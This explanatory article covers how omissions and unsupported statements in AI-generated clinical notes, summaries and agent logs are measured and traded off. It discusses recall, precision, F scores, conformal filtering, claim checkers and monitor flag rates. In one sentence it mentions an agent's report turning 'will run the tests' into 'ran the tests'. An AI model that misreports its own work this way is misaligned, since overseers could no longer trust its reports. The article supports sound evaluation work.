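# Omissions and false statements in AI summaries and logs: how they trade off and which errors safety evaluations should put first

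## What do recall and precision mean for a summary or a log?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now write many records that people used to write. Ambient scribes listen to medical consultations and draft the doctors' notes. Meeting software summarizes discussions. AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands and using other software, report what they did. Readers usually have not seen the material behind these records, and the records can omit something that mattered or include something that never happened. Trying to reduce one error often increases the other, so anyone who tests these systems has to decide how much each matters. Testers usually start with two measures from the study of search engines, recall and precision.

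The *source* is the conversation, document or agent run that a record describes. An *omission* is something that the source establishes and the record should contain but doesn't. A *commission error* is a statement in the record that the source does not support. It is *added* if nothing in the source corresponds to it, and *altered* if the source contains the fact but the record states it incorrectly.

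Commercial products make all of these errors. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three ambient scribes. One note included a prescription but omitted the patient's allergy status, although the doctor had asked about allergies and got an answer. Another altered a paracetamol dose, giving one 500mg tablet up to four times a day when the doctor had allowed two tablets each time. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible on the recording, but the note added a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

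Checking whether a claim is false is different from checking whether the source supports it. Reiter, in *Dont ignore omissions!* (2026), describes a hallucination as generated text that is not true. Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI*, count any claim that the patient's data do not substantiate as a precision error. The test of support is easier to apply because a checker needs only the source, but it gives slightly odd results in some cases. For example, a scribe makes no precision error by recording the wrong year for an operation if the patient misremembered it, but does make one by correctly guessing the sex of a patient who never stated it.

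### Why recall needs an answer key

To check precision, a tester looks in the source for support for each statement in the record. Recall is harder to check because most of what a summary leaves out is left out on purpose. Reiter contrasts this with translation, where any lost sentence is an error because all the original content should carry over. A summary should include the content its purpose requires, and further detail can make it less useful.

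If testers measured recall against everything in the source, a scribe that pasted in the whole transcript would score highest. Manning, Raghavan and Schütze (2008), in the textbook section *Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets*, describe the same problem in search engines, where returning every document for every query always gives a recall of 1 but very low precision.

Testers therefore compare the record with an *answer key*, a list of the facts that a correct record should contain. Recall depends on how many facts are judged important enough to list. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had models extract the facts from consultation transcripts, and the models wrote longer lists than people did. Even after the researchers separated core facts from contextual ones, the core lists averaged between 24.8 and 32.6 facts per consultation, depending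 on where the consultations came from, compared with 24.1 on the lists written by people. Fox and colleagues accept that a concise note can leave out some of these facts. The same note could have a recall of 0.80 against the long list and well above that against the short one.

A log needs to include more than a summary does. Someone who reads it after a data leak may need to know about an event that looked trivial when it happened, and nobody could have picked that event out in advance. The answer key for a log therefore includes every event of the kinds the log is meant to cover.

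Recall also depends on the unit counted. Roberts and colleagues point out that one can measure it by document or by fact, and that a search can miss several clinical notes without losing a fact if another note contains it. The same is true of logs. If an agent deletes a folder and the deletion produces two hundred lines of output, a record with one line naming the deleted folder has very low recall by line but complete recall of the fact that the agent deleted it.

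### The formulas

The bookkeeping is older than language models. In the 1990s the Message Understanding Conferences ran contests for programs that extract facts from articles, and the scoring guide for the seventh contest, *MUC-7 Test Scores*, sorts every item into one of four main outcomes. An item is correct, incorrect (altered, in the terms above), missing, or spurious (added). Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{altered} + \text{missing}}$$

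$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{altered} + \text{added}}$$

The denominator is the number of items in the answer key for recall and the number of statements in the record for precision.

To get a single score, evaluators mostly use the F measure, which goes back to C. J. van Rijsbergen's chapter *Evaluation* in his textbook *Information Retrieval* (1979). With P for precision and R for recall,

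$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Van Rijsbergen introduced β to describe a user who attaches β times as much importance to recall as to precision. F1 weights the two equally, F2 gives more weight to recall, and values of β below 1 give more weight to precision. The formula is a weighted harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers when they differ greatly. An ordinary average would be a poor choice because, as Manning and colleagues show, a search engine that returned every document would always score at least 50%. If one document in 10,000 were relevant, its harmonic mean would be 0.02%.

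It helps to put the four counts back into the formula:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\text{correct}}{(1+\beta^2)(\text{correct}+\text{altered}) + \beta^2\,\text{missing} + \text{added}}$$

In this form, a missing fact weighs four times as much as an added one under F2, although β = 2 is usually explained as "twice as important". An altered fact weighs five times as much as an added one. Under F1, missing and added facts weigh the same, and an altered fact weighs twice as much as either.

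All of this assumes that statements and facts match one to one, which is often untrue in free text. A statement can be faithful to the source and match nothing in the answer key. The contest rules would count it as spurious, but in a summary it is at worst clutter. Precision therefore depends on what testers check the statements against. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) compares AI-generated notes with clinicians' notes. The generated notes contain 36.9 claims on average, and the clinicians' notes contain 19.1. If claims matched one to one, precision at those averages could not exceed about 0.52, even if every extra claim were true to the conversation. Such a score measures how well the claims agree with the clinician's note, rather than whether the source supports them.

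### One note, scored

Suppose the answer key for a consultation lists 20 facts. Five are critical, meaning an error in them could change the patient's treatment. The scribe's note contains 18 statements.

| Outcome | Count | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16 | |
| Altered | 1 | A drug appears at the wrong dose |
| Added | 1 | The note mentions a referral that nobody made |
| Missing | 3 | One of the three is an allergy |

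Precision is 16/18, or 0.89. Recall is 16/20, or 0.80. F1 is 0.84 and F2 is 0.82. Of the five critical facts, all but the dose and the allergy are correct, so recall on critical facts is 3/5, or 0.60.

A note can have high precision and still leave out most of what it should include. A note with only nine statements, eight of them correct, would also have a precision of 0.89, but its recall would be 0.40. Neither measure reflects how much an error or omission matters. Precision would still be 0.89 if the error concerned the patient's shoe size instead of a dose, and recall would still be 0.80 if the note included the allergy but omitted a detail about the patient's commute.

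Moving from F1 to F2 lowers the score by only 0.02, and a larger β would not lower it much more. F always lies between precision and recall, so for this note it cannot fall below 0.80, let alone reach the 0.60 that would worry a doctor. β changes the relative weight of the two kinds of error, but the formula does not account for severity (how much harm an error could do if nobody corrected it). Recall on critical facts does account for severity, but it relies on a small sample. With five critical facts in the key, each one changes the figure by 0.20, so a tester would want many notes before trusting it.

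The scores also fail to fix how many errors there were. These three notes are indistinguishable by precision, recall or any F score:

| | Correct | Altered | Added | Missing | Precision | Recall | F1 | Errors in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The note above | 16 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 5 |
| More alterations | 16 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 4 |
| No alterations | 16 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 6 |

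In *Performance Measures For Information Extraction*, Makhoul, Kubala and colleagues (2000) objected that the F measure discounts plain omissions and additions relative to alterations, whatever the value of β. They thought this made systems look better than they were. They proposed dividing the total number of errors by the length of the answer key, which removes that discount and gives 0.25, 0.20 and 0.30 for the three notes. They also allowed for different weights on alterations, omissions and additions in particular applications, but weighting omissions more heavily would still give a missing allergy the same weight as a missing trivial detail.

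### Errors that count as both kinds

The wrong dose lowers recall because the true dose is missing from the note, and it lowers precision because the note gives a false one. A tester who reports "four facts lost and two unsupported statements" has described five errors, because the dose is in both counts. Reporting both counts is fine as long as nobody adds them together.

Dropped qualifiers are harder to classify. A writer who shortens "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" has only left out a word, but the note now asserts a diagnosis that nobody made. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested three language models on 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 expressions of uncertainty or absence, each tied to a particular finding. The models had to summarise the documents for a colleague or rewrite them in plain language. Without an instruction to preserve uncertainty, they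 kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and turned roughly two in five of the expressions into definite assertions. These were smaller models (gpt-oss-120b, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku-4.5), so the rate may not hold for larger ones. Clinicians drop qualifiers too. Fox and colleagues checked clinicians' reference notes against the transcripts and found "i think you've got a little contusion" written up as a definite diagnosis.

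The lost qualifier can also concern time. In the scribe census by Fox and colleagues, a doctor still had to arrange an ECG (a heart tracing) with reception, but the note recorded it as performed that day. In another consultation, the doctor proposed a thumb splint, then immediately changed his mind and chose a wrist brace, but the note recorded the splint as applied. The same error can occur in an agent's report when "will run the tests" becomes "ran the tests".

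These errors also occur outside medicine. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a paper on hallucination detection, includes instructions for writing business texts designed to induce this error, such as confusing "may acquire" with "will acquire". The instructions also cover merged claims. For example, a bank expands its equities desk in London and opens a fixed-income operation in Frankfurt, but the summary has it expanding both businesses in both cities. That combination is false, even though every word has a basis in the source.

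Evaluators classify these errors differently. One checklist item in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) is whether a summary overstates a conclusion by omitting hedging words, which treats the error as an omission with a consequence. Fox and colleagues put the ECG error under "wrong output", a separate category from omissions. The practical rule is to check the text that remains. If it asserts something the source does not support, the error is an alteration and counts against both measures. If it is still accurate, the error is an omission. By this rule, a blank allergy field is an omission, but "no known allergies", written for a patient who reported one, is an alteration, even though a hurried reader might take them to mean the same thing.

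### Raw log, summary and flag

Safety work on AI agents involves three things that are easy to confuse. The *raw log* is the record that software writes automatically as events happen, before any model selects from it or rewrites it. The *summary* is a shorter account that a model or a person makes from the log. A *flag* is a signal that someone should look at a particular record or event. It may come from a *judge*, a language model instructed to check a record against its source.

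A summary is based on a log, and the log on the events themselves, so losses multiply. If a log captures 90% of the events that matter and the summary includes 80% of those, the reader of the summary learns about only 72%. A tester who compares the summary only with the log will measure a recall of 80% and miss the events that the log left out. Anyone who still has the log can add what the summary omitted, but not events that the log never captured.

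A flag is a yes-or-no decision, so it has an outcome that a summary lacks: correct silence. No one can count the things that a summary rightly did not mention, but one can count the harmless events that a monitor rightly left alone. This allows two further rates. The *detection rate* is the share of serious events (or faulty records) that get a flag, which is recall under another name. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless events (or sound records) that get one. It is a different number from one minus precision, and the gap can be enormous when serious events are rare. Van Rijsbergen gives the relation, with G for the share of all events that are serious:

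$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{detection rate} \times G}{\text{detection rate} \times G + \text{false-alarm rate} \times (1-G)}$$

Suppose one event in a thousand is serious, and a monitor flags 90% of the serious events and 1% of the harmless ones. Its precision is then about 0.08, so eleven of every twelve flags mark harmless events. Accuracy would not be a useful measure here either, since a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

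A flag with a precision of 0.08 may still be worth having, because each false flag only requires someone to check the log. But a summary would be worthless if the source supported only 8% of its statements.

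## Why does cutting one kind of error often increase the other?

A system that writes a record usually has more possible statements than it should include, some better supported than others. If it includes only the best-supported ones, it omits others that are true, but if it accepts weaker evidence, it also includes false ones. Many of the usual ways to make a record more careful or more complete only change how much evidence the system requires, so they reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

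### A confidence threshold

Suppose a scribe has ten candidate statements about a consultation, whose probabilities of being true to the source are 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose these probabilities are *calibrated*, so that, for example, about 80% of statements rated 0.8 are true. They add up to 6.2, so the expected number of true statements is 6.2. The scribe includes every statement whose probability is at or above a threshold.

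| Statements kept | Number kept | Expected true | Expected false | Expected true but left out | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or above | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 or above | 7 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| All | 10 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 0 | 0.62 | 1 |

Raising the probability threshold for including a statement lowers commission errors and increases omissions. This has to happen if the probabilities are calibrated. A higher threshold removes only the statements least likely to be true, so the note's expected precision rises. It adds no statements, so recall can't rise.

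As the threshold drops, the added statements are also more likely to be false. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.5 adds an average of 1.8 true statements and 1.2 false ones, but the last three statements added include an average of 0.9 true and 2.1 false. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

The recall of 1 in the bottom row is calculated only over the ten candidates. If the microphone didn't pick up the patient's answer about allergies, changing the threshold can't add it to the note.

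The trade-off is less steep when the probabilities separate true statements from false ones well. If six statements had a probability of 0.97 and the other four had 0.095, the expected number of true statements would still be 6.2, but keeping only the six would give a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.94. If all ten had a probability of 0.62, dropping statements would reduce recall without improving precision.

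### Deleting unsupported statements after drafting

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied conformal filtering, which applies a threshold to a finished draft. (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a search step finds passages for the model to write from.) A model splits the draft into single claims, and a scorer rates how well a reference text supports each one. The filter deletes every claim that scores below the threshold and merges the rest back into a paragraph.

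To set the threshold, the researchers start with answers whose claims are already labeled true or false. For each answer, they find the lowest threshold that removes every false claim, then pick one threshold high enough for, say, 95% of the answers. If new answers resemble these, at least 95% of them should have no false claims left after filtering.

A filter can only delete statements, so it can't restore facts the draft left out. The note scored earlier had 16 correct statements out of 18, and its answer key had 20 facts. A perfect filter would delete the wrong dose and the invented referral, raising precision from 0.89 to 1. Recall would stay at 0.80 because the wrong dose never counted as correct, although the dose would now be an omission instead of an alteration. If the filter also deleted two correct statements, recall would fall to 0.70. Filtering therefore lowers recall only when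 the filter misclassifies correct statements as false.

Real filters delete many correct statements. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, answer 60 questions from each of three question sets. Before filtering, between 56% and 76% of answers contained no unsupported claim. Filtering with a 95% target raised that share to 96–97%, but it kept only 4–31% of the claims and left between half and nine-tenths of the answers empty.

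An empty answer contains no unsupported claims, so it counts as a success. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) separates the two ways of succeeding. With N for "the answer keeps at least one claim" and S for "every claim it keeps is supported",

$$\Pr(S) = 1 - \Pr(N) + \Pr(N)\,\Pr(S \mid N)$$

A filter that emptied every answer would score 100%. In the same paper's tests with GPT-6 and a Llama model, stricter targets again gave more fully supported answers and fewer non-empty ones. The size of the drop in non-empty answers varied between settings.

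Stricter filtering sometimes fails to improve precision. When Rehman and Yeh raised the target from 80% to 95% for GPT-4o-mini on one question set, the share of claims kept fell from 44.7% to 4.4%, and the share of kept claims that were supported fell from 87.1% to 82.1%. Their scorer measured how similar each claim was to the retrieved documents, and a claim with the wrong date can be very similar to a document with the right one. The drop in precision might also be noise, since only about three answers in each test set of 30 still contained any claims.

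A better scorer loses fewer true claims. Chen and colleagues found that a scorer with access to the reference text kept more of the true claims on mathematics problems than one without it. They also found that the guarantee failed when the new answers differed from those used to set the threshold. When they set the threshold on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to another model's answers, the share of answers free of false claims could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. Planting plausible false claims in the answers had the same effect. Adding such claims to the threshold-setting data brought the share back up but left many more answers empty.

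### Length limits

A length limit increases omissions because fewer facts fit. It reduces the number of commission errors because a shorter text makes fewer statements, but each statement is not necessarily more reliable. Suppose that 5% of a model's statements are unsupported at any length and that errors occur independently. About 64% of its 20-statement summaries will contain at least one error, compared with 40% of its ten-statement summaries. A tester who counts faulty summaries will therefore see a large improvement with the shorter summaries, even though precision is 0.95 at both lengths.

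This affects how to interpret results such as those in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026), which reports that constraints such as length limits reduced unfaithfulness by up to 30%. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) tested the effect of brevity directly and found that concise answers scored higher on faithfulness than verbose ones, but that verbose answers scored higher once the researchers statistically adjusted for length.

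The 2026 paper *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* steered the same models towards either completeness or conciseness. Switching a LLaMA model from completeness to conciseness cut its completeness score from 3.51 to 2.79 and raised its faithfulness score from 0.88 to 0.91. For SummLLaMA, a version of LLaMA specialized for summaries, completeness fell from 3.43 to 2.40 and faithfulness stayed at 0.94. Both models lost a lot of content, but only LLaMA became more faithful, and its gain was small compared with the variation between summaries.

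Pressure to be brief can also create commission errors, because a writer who has to save words may merge two claims or drop a qualifier. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) describes models rewarded during training only for hitting a target length. The training appears to have made hallucinations worse in some summaries of English news. Quality scores rose on Japanese news, where the reference summaries were already short.

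### Instructions to be explicit or accurate

Developers often tell a model to state only what is explicit in the source. This should reduce additions, but it makes the model omit more of what the source establishes but doesn't state. For example, one line in an agent's log may show that the agent deleted a folder, and a much earlier line may show that the folder held the backups. The deletion of the backups isn't explicit in any line, so a model that follows the instruction strictly will leave it out, even though it may be the most important fact in the log.

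*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a prompt of this kind, which told the model to rely only on the retrieved passages and to flag insufficient evidence. Faithfulness stayed between 0.893 and 0.902 whichever search method was used. The paper credits the prompt, which is plausible, but comparing search methods can't establish that. The faithfulness measure penalizes only claims that contradict the passages, so the score rose to 0.978 when the model was given no passages to contradict.

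A more general request for accuracy can backfire. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models. Four were widely used in January 2024, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2. The other six were newer models tested in March 2025, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

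They looked for conclusions broader than the original ones. A summary could broaden a result by applying it to a whole category instead of the people studied, changing the past tense to the present, or turning the result into a recommendation. In one abstract, dulaglutide at either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B described it as an effective and safe treatment option for these young people. Leaving out the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo increases both omissions and false statements, as does shortening "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia".

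Overall, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries as in the original abstracts. They were nine times as high for ChatGPT-4o and 39 times as high for LLaMA 3.3 70B, while none of the Claude models differed significantly from the originals. Odds ratios exaggerate differences when the outcome is common, so the raw counts are easier to interpret. With a plain request for a summary, 89 of LLaMA's 100 summaries of medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion, compared with 20 of the abstracts. For 100 medical articles, the odds were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in those that experts wrote for other doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*.

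The accuracy prompt, with its instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies, nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with the plain request (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). On the medical abstracts, the number of summaries with a broad conclusion rose from 46 to 87 out of 100 for DeepSeek and from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o. It fell only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 31 to 24. A different prompt, with an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step, made no significant difference.

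Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the accuracy prompt may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. They tried only one wording, and the confidence interval is wide. Some of the conclusions they counted as broad are fairly mild, since a change of tense is enough to count. The result is a good reason to test an accuracy instruction before relying on it, but newer models may respond differently. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, was more promising. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, but the study did not measure whether those summaries left out more.

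### How many passages to retrieve

When the source is too long to give to a model whole, such as a patient's full medical history, a search step selects passages first. Roberts and colleagues point out that the search may then fail to return a fact, or the model may receive the fact and leave it out. Retrieving more passages helps only with the first problem.

*Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) explains that retrieving more passages also brings in more irrelevant material, because each question has only a limited number of relevant passages. If there are three, at least 17 of any 20 passages retrieved are irrelevant. Some of these can mislead the model. For example, an old medication list could lead it to record a drug that the patient stopped taking years ago.

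Models can ignore much of the irrelevant material, so the final text often suffers less than the search results. In *AuthTrace* (2026), increasing the number of passages from 5 to 10 to 15 lowered the share that supported the answer, but the answers became more accurate at each step. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested between 1 and 20 documents with Gemini 2.5 Flash. As the number of documents grew, its precision measure for the selected documents fell steadily from 95% to 73%. The share of exactly correct answers stayed between 41% and 46% and was highest at 5 and 10 documents. A single document often held too little information, and sets of 20 included more documents that contradicted each other.

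The best number of passages to give a model also depends on whether its answer has to cite the right evidence. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) tested GPT-5, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 50 questions that each needed several facts, with between 4 and 200 passages. The models answered more questions correctly when they had more passages. But all three gave the most answers that were both correct and properly evidenced with only four passages, even though the top four contained all the necessary facts for just 14% of the questions. The models were worse at citing the right passages when they had more to choose from, which is a problem for any record whose readers need to trace a statement to its source.

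### When both errors fall, or both rise

The trade-off holds for a given system at a given level of ability, but a better model can reduce one error without increasing the other. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on the same 1,800 conversations, with the same one-line instruction to summarize them. It measured completeness (recall against a list of key facts) and faithfulness (precision against the conversation).

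| Model | Completeness (%) | Faithfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 42.6 | 93.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.1 | 95.2 |
| GPT-4o | 59.6 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5 | 81.7 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 59.8 | 95.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 68.9 | 93.9 |

GPT-5 missed 18% of the key facts and GPT-4o missed 40%, though they were almost equally faithful. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model in its family, did worse than GPT-4.1 on both measures. The trade-off reappears between the two versions of Qwen3-235B. The version that reasons before answering included more of the key facts, but the conversation didn't support a larger share of its statements.

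A more complete summary can contain more false statements even when its precision hasn't changed. At a precision of 96.4%, a summary with 20 statements contains 0.7 unsupported ones on average, and a summary with 30 contains 1.1.

*Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) also found that, across the methods it compared, summaries closer to a reference summary tended to be less faithful to the source (correlation −0.685). But GPT-5 was the most faithful of all, which the paper attributes to reasoning built into the model rather than reasoning steps added by a prompt.

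A better workflow can also help. The simplest change is to have the filter correct errors instead of deleting them. In the note scored earlier, replacing the wrong dose with the right one would raise precision from 0.89 to 0.94 and recall from 0.80 to 0.85.

Planning what to cover before writing also seems to help with both kinds of error. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes CRUCIBLE, a system that first builds a list of short questions and answers that its text should cover. It uses the list to guide both the search and the writing, and tracks which source each item came from. It covered a larger share of the key facts than an earlier system, GINGER, and its citations supported the text better. In *Plan-and-Write* (2025), a prompt that had the model plan before writing to a target length scored highest of the prompts tested on both faithfulness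 (0.96) and completeness (0.85).

A poor workflow can make both errors worse. In *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization*, Ryu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models summarize English news articles in 24 other languages. They scored the summaries for consistency with the source and for relevance, which reflects whether a summary picks out the important content. For languages with little training data, a small model, Tiny-Aya-Global, scored 3.20 for consistency and 3.10 for relevance when it summarized first and then translated the summary, but only 2.02 and 1.62 when it translated the whole article first. The researchers think mistakes in the long translation carried over into the summary. A larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored at least 4 on both measures in either order.

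## How are false statements and omissions measured?

Automated checks for false statements have become fairly accurate. Checks for omissions are less developed, and the answer keys they rely on often contain errors.

### Checking each claim

Most claim checkers split the record into single claims, search the source for passages relevant to each claim, and judge whether those passages support it. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) does this for summaries of hospital stays, using the patient's other notes as the source. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, splits the summary into claims and the notes into facts. The system then retrieves up to 50 facts for each claim, and the same model judges whether they support it.

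The judge labels each claim "Supported" if the notes fully back it, "Not Supported" if they contradict it or back only part of it, and "Not Addressed" if they don't mention it. An altered statement would usually get "Not Supported" and an added one "Not Addressed". For example, the judge marked as "Not Supported" a summary's claim that a patient was put on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, the tube was for a procedure.

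Any of the steps can fail. One summary listed a chest X-ray, CT scans, a heart ultrasound and other tests, which together showed no sign of several conditions, including an infection around the eye. When the model split this into separate claims, one claim was that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye. Leaving sentences whole avoids such nonsensical claims, but a sentence with both a true and a false claim then gets only one label.

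If the search misses the relevant passage, a true claim looks unsupported. Chung and colleagues found that the judge agreed with doctors more often when it received more facts. Agreement was still rising at 50 facts, the most their hardware could handle, so some of the errors such a checker reports are probably failures of its own search. The checker also treats the notes as true, so a claim that repeats an old misdiagnosis will pass.

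Testers can check whether a passage supports a claim with an *entailment* model, which is smaller than a large language model and trained to decide whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, if a doctor says a patient can take two tablets up to four times a day, that contradicts a note that gives the dose as one tablet, but it neither supports nor contradicts a claim about allergies. Testers often average the results over all the sentences in a summary, as Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala do in *CHI* (2026) with an entailment measure called SummaC. Averaging can hide a serious error, because a summary of twenty sentences can still score 0.95 if the source contradicts one of them and supports the rest.

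A *question-answering* check turns a claim in the record into a question, such as how many tablets the patient can take at once. It answers the question once from the record and once from the source, then compares the answers. The check can also start with questions written from the source. If one has no answer in the record, the record has omitted something. This only helps if the questions cover what matters, so the list of questions serves as an answer key.

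Katwe and colleagues propose checking names, relationships and numbers separately, because a summary can name the right buyer in a takeover and still put the price at $4.2 billion instead of $2.8 billion. Their measure accepts numbers that are within 5% of each other, to allow for rounding. It would therefore accept a temperature of 38.5°C in place of 37.0°C, although the first is a fever and the second is normal. The measure ranked 16 older summarization systems in roughly the same order as human raters did (correlation 0.66, compared with 0.53 for ROUGE, which counts overlapping words). This suggests it could help someone choose between systems, but a correlation between system averages doesn't show that it can identify which individual summaries are wrong.

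### How accurate are claim checkers?

To test their system, Chung and colleagues had three doctors label each of about 13,000 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. A majority vote settled most labels, and other doctors decided the rest. On model-written summaries, the system agreed with the final label for 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of single claims. The best figure was 93.2% in the later version of the study, published in *NEJM AI*, according to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026). HLTH compares this with 88.5%, the highest rate of agreement between doctors, and reports that the researchers think automated checking can be more consistent than manual review.

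The comparison flatters the system. The 88.5% is how often two doctors agreed with each other, while the 93.2% is how often the system agreed with a label that several doctors had settled. Two doctors usually disagree when either of them makes a mistake, so each is right more often than they agree. If there are two possible labels and each doctor is right with probability *p*, independently of the other, they agree with probability

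$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Setting this to 0.885 gives *p* = 0.94. The same calculation for both units, using the figures from the 2025 version, gives:

| | Two doctors agree with each other | One doctor is right (estimate) | The system agrees with the settled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 84.7% | 92% | 92.7% |
| Single claims | 88.5% | 94% | 88.8% |

On this rough estimate, the system is about as good as one doctor at checking sentences and somewhat worse at checking single claims. The middle column could be off by a few points, because doctors probably make some of the same mistakes and they had three labels to choose from. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026), the latest release of data by Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, lists only open models with at most 70 billion parameters as judges, so a stronger model might do better.

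Like accuracy, overall agreement can be high even if a checker catches no errors. In one example in the paper, the system approved 27 of 30 claims, so a checker that approved everything would agree with it 90% of the time. Agreement between the three doctors fell to 31–34% on statements that at least one of them marked "Not Supported". When one doctor disagrees with the other two, only one of the three pairs agrees, so a figure near a third suggests that all three rarely chose "Not Supported" together. Anyone choosing a checker should therefore ask for its detection rate on faulty statements and its false-alarm rate on sound ones.

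The system did worse on summaries written by people. Even with "Not Supported" and "Not Addressed" merged into one label, it agreed with the doctors on about 79% of statements. The people who wrote those summaries knew things that weren't in the available notes, so the summaries contained many true statements that the notes didn't support.

Claim checkers do much worse on hard cases. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains 660 summaries of short passages, mostly ones on which popular detectors had disagreed, with hallucinations marked by people. The best of twelve detectors, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 58%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty summaries a detector flags and the share of sound ones it leaves alone, so guessing gives 50%. Most of the researchers work at Vectara, a company that makes some of the detectors tested. The result applies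 only to summaries chosen for their difficulty, and the detectors are now old.

Human annotators also had trouble agreeing on the labels in *FaithBench*. In some batches, their agreement before discussion was no better than chance. Some disagreements were about true, harmless additions, such as common knowledge that wasn't in the passage. A strict test of support counts these as commission errors, but a reader might welcome them.

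### Why omissions get less attention

Claim checkers typically can't detect omissions, and Chung and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't either. Reiter searched the papers from ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, and got 96 hits for "hallucination" and none for "omission". For EMNLP 2025, another large conference, the counts were 64 and 1. In an archive of papers up to early 2024, about five times as many papers concerned hallucination as omission.

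These counts only roughly indicate what researchers have focused on. Many papers study omissions under other names, such as completeness, coverage or recall. Zhou and colleagues, for example, measured omissions in their comparison of 28 models but called the measure completeness. The word "hallucination" also covers false answers from chatbots and false descriptions of images, so many of the 96 papers may not be about summaries. Reiter describes the ACL search as quick, so comparing it with the older archive gives only weak evidence that interest in omissions has fallen.

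Differences in vocabulary probably don't explain the whole gap. Reiter suggests that researchers prefer problems they already understand, and hallucinations are easier to detect. A claim checker can start from a sentence in the record, but no sentence marks where something was omitted.

### Listing what a summary should contain

The Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau published in 2004, is one of the older ways to build an answer key. Several people summarize the same source, and annotators mark the facts in each summary. Each fact's weight is the number of writers who included it. The annotators then add up the weights of the facts in the summary they are testing. They originally did this by hand, but later researchers automated it.

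Suppose four doctors summarize a consultation:

| Fact | Doctors who included it |
|---|---|
| The patient has chest pain | 4 |
| The patient is allergic to penicillin | 4 |
| The doctor changed a dose | 3 |
| The patient needs a follow-up appointment | 2 |
| The patient smokes | 2 |
| The patient has a long commute | 1 |

An AI summary that includes the chest pain, the dose change and the commute has a total weight of 8. The original method divides this by the highest total possible with three facts, which is 11, for a score of 0.73. But a summary that included only the chest pain would score 4/4, or 1, despite omitting the allergy. A later version of the method fixes this by dividing by the highest total possible with the average number of facts in the human summaries. The four doctors included four facts each on average, and the highest total for four facts is 13, so the first summary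 would score 0.62 and the second 0.31. The later version is therefore better for measuring omissions.

The weights measure how many people mention a fact, not how much it matters. If only one of the four doctors noticed a dangerous interaction between two of the patient's drugs, the interaction would get the same weight as the commute.

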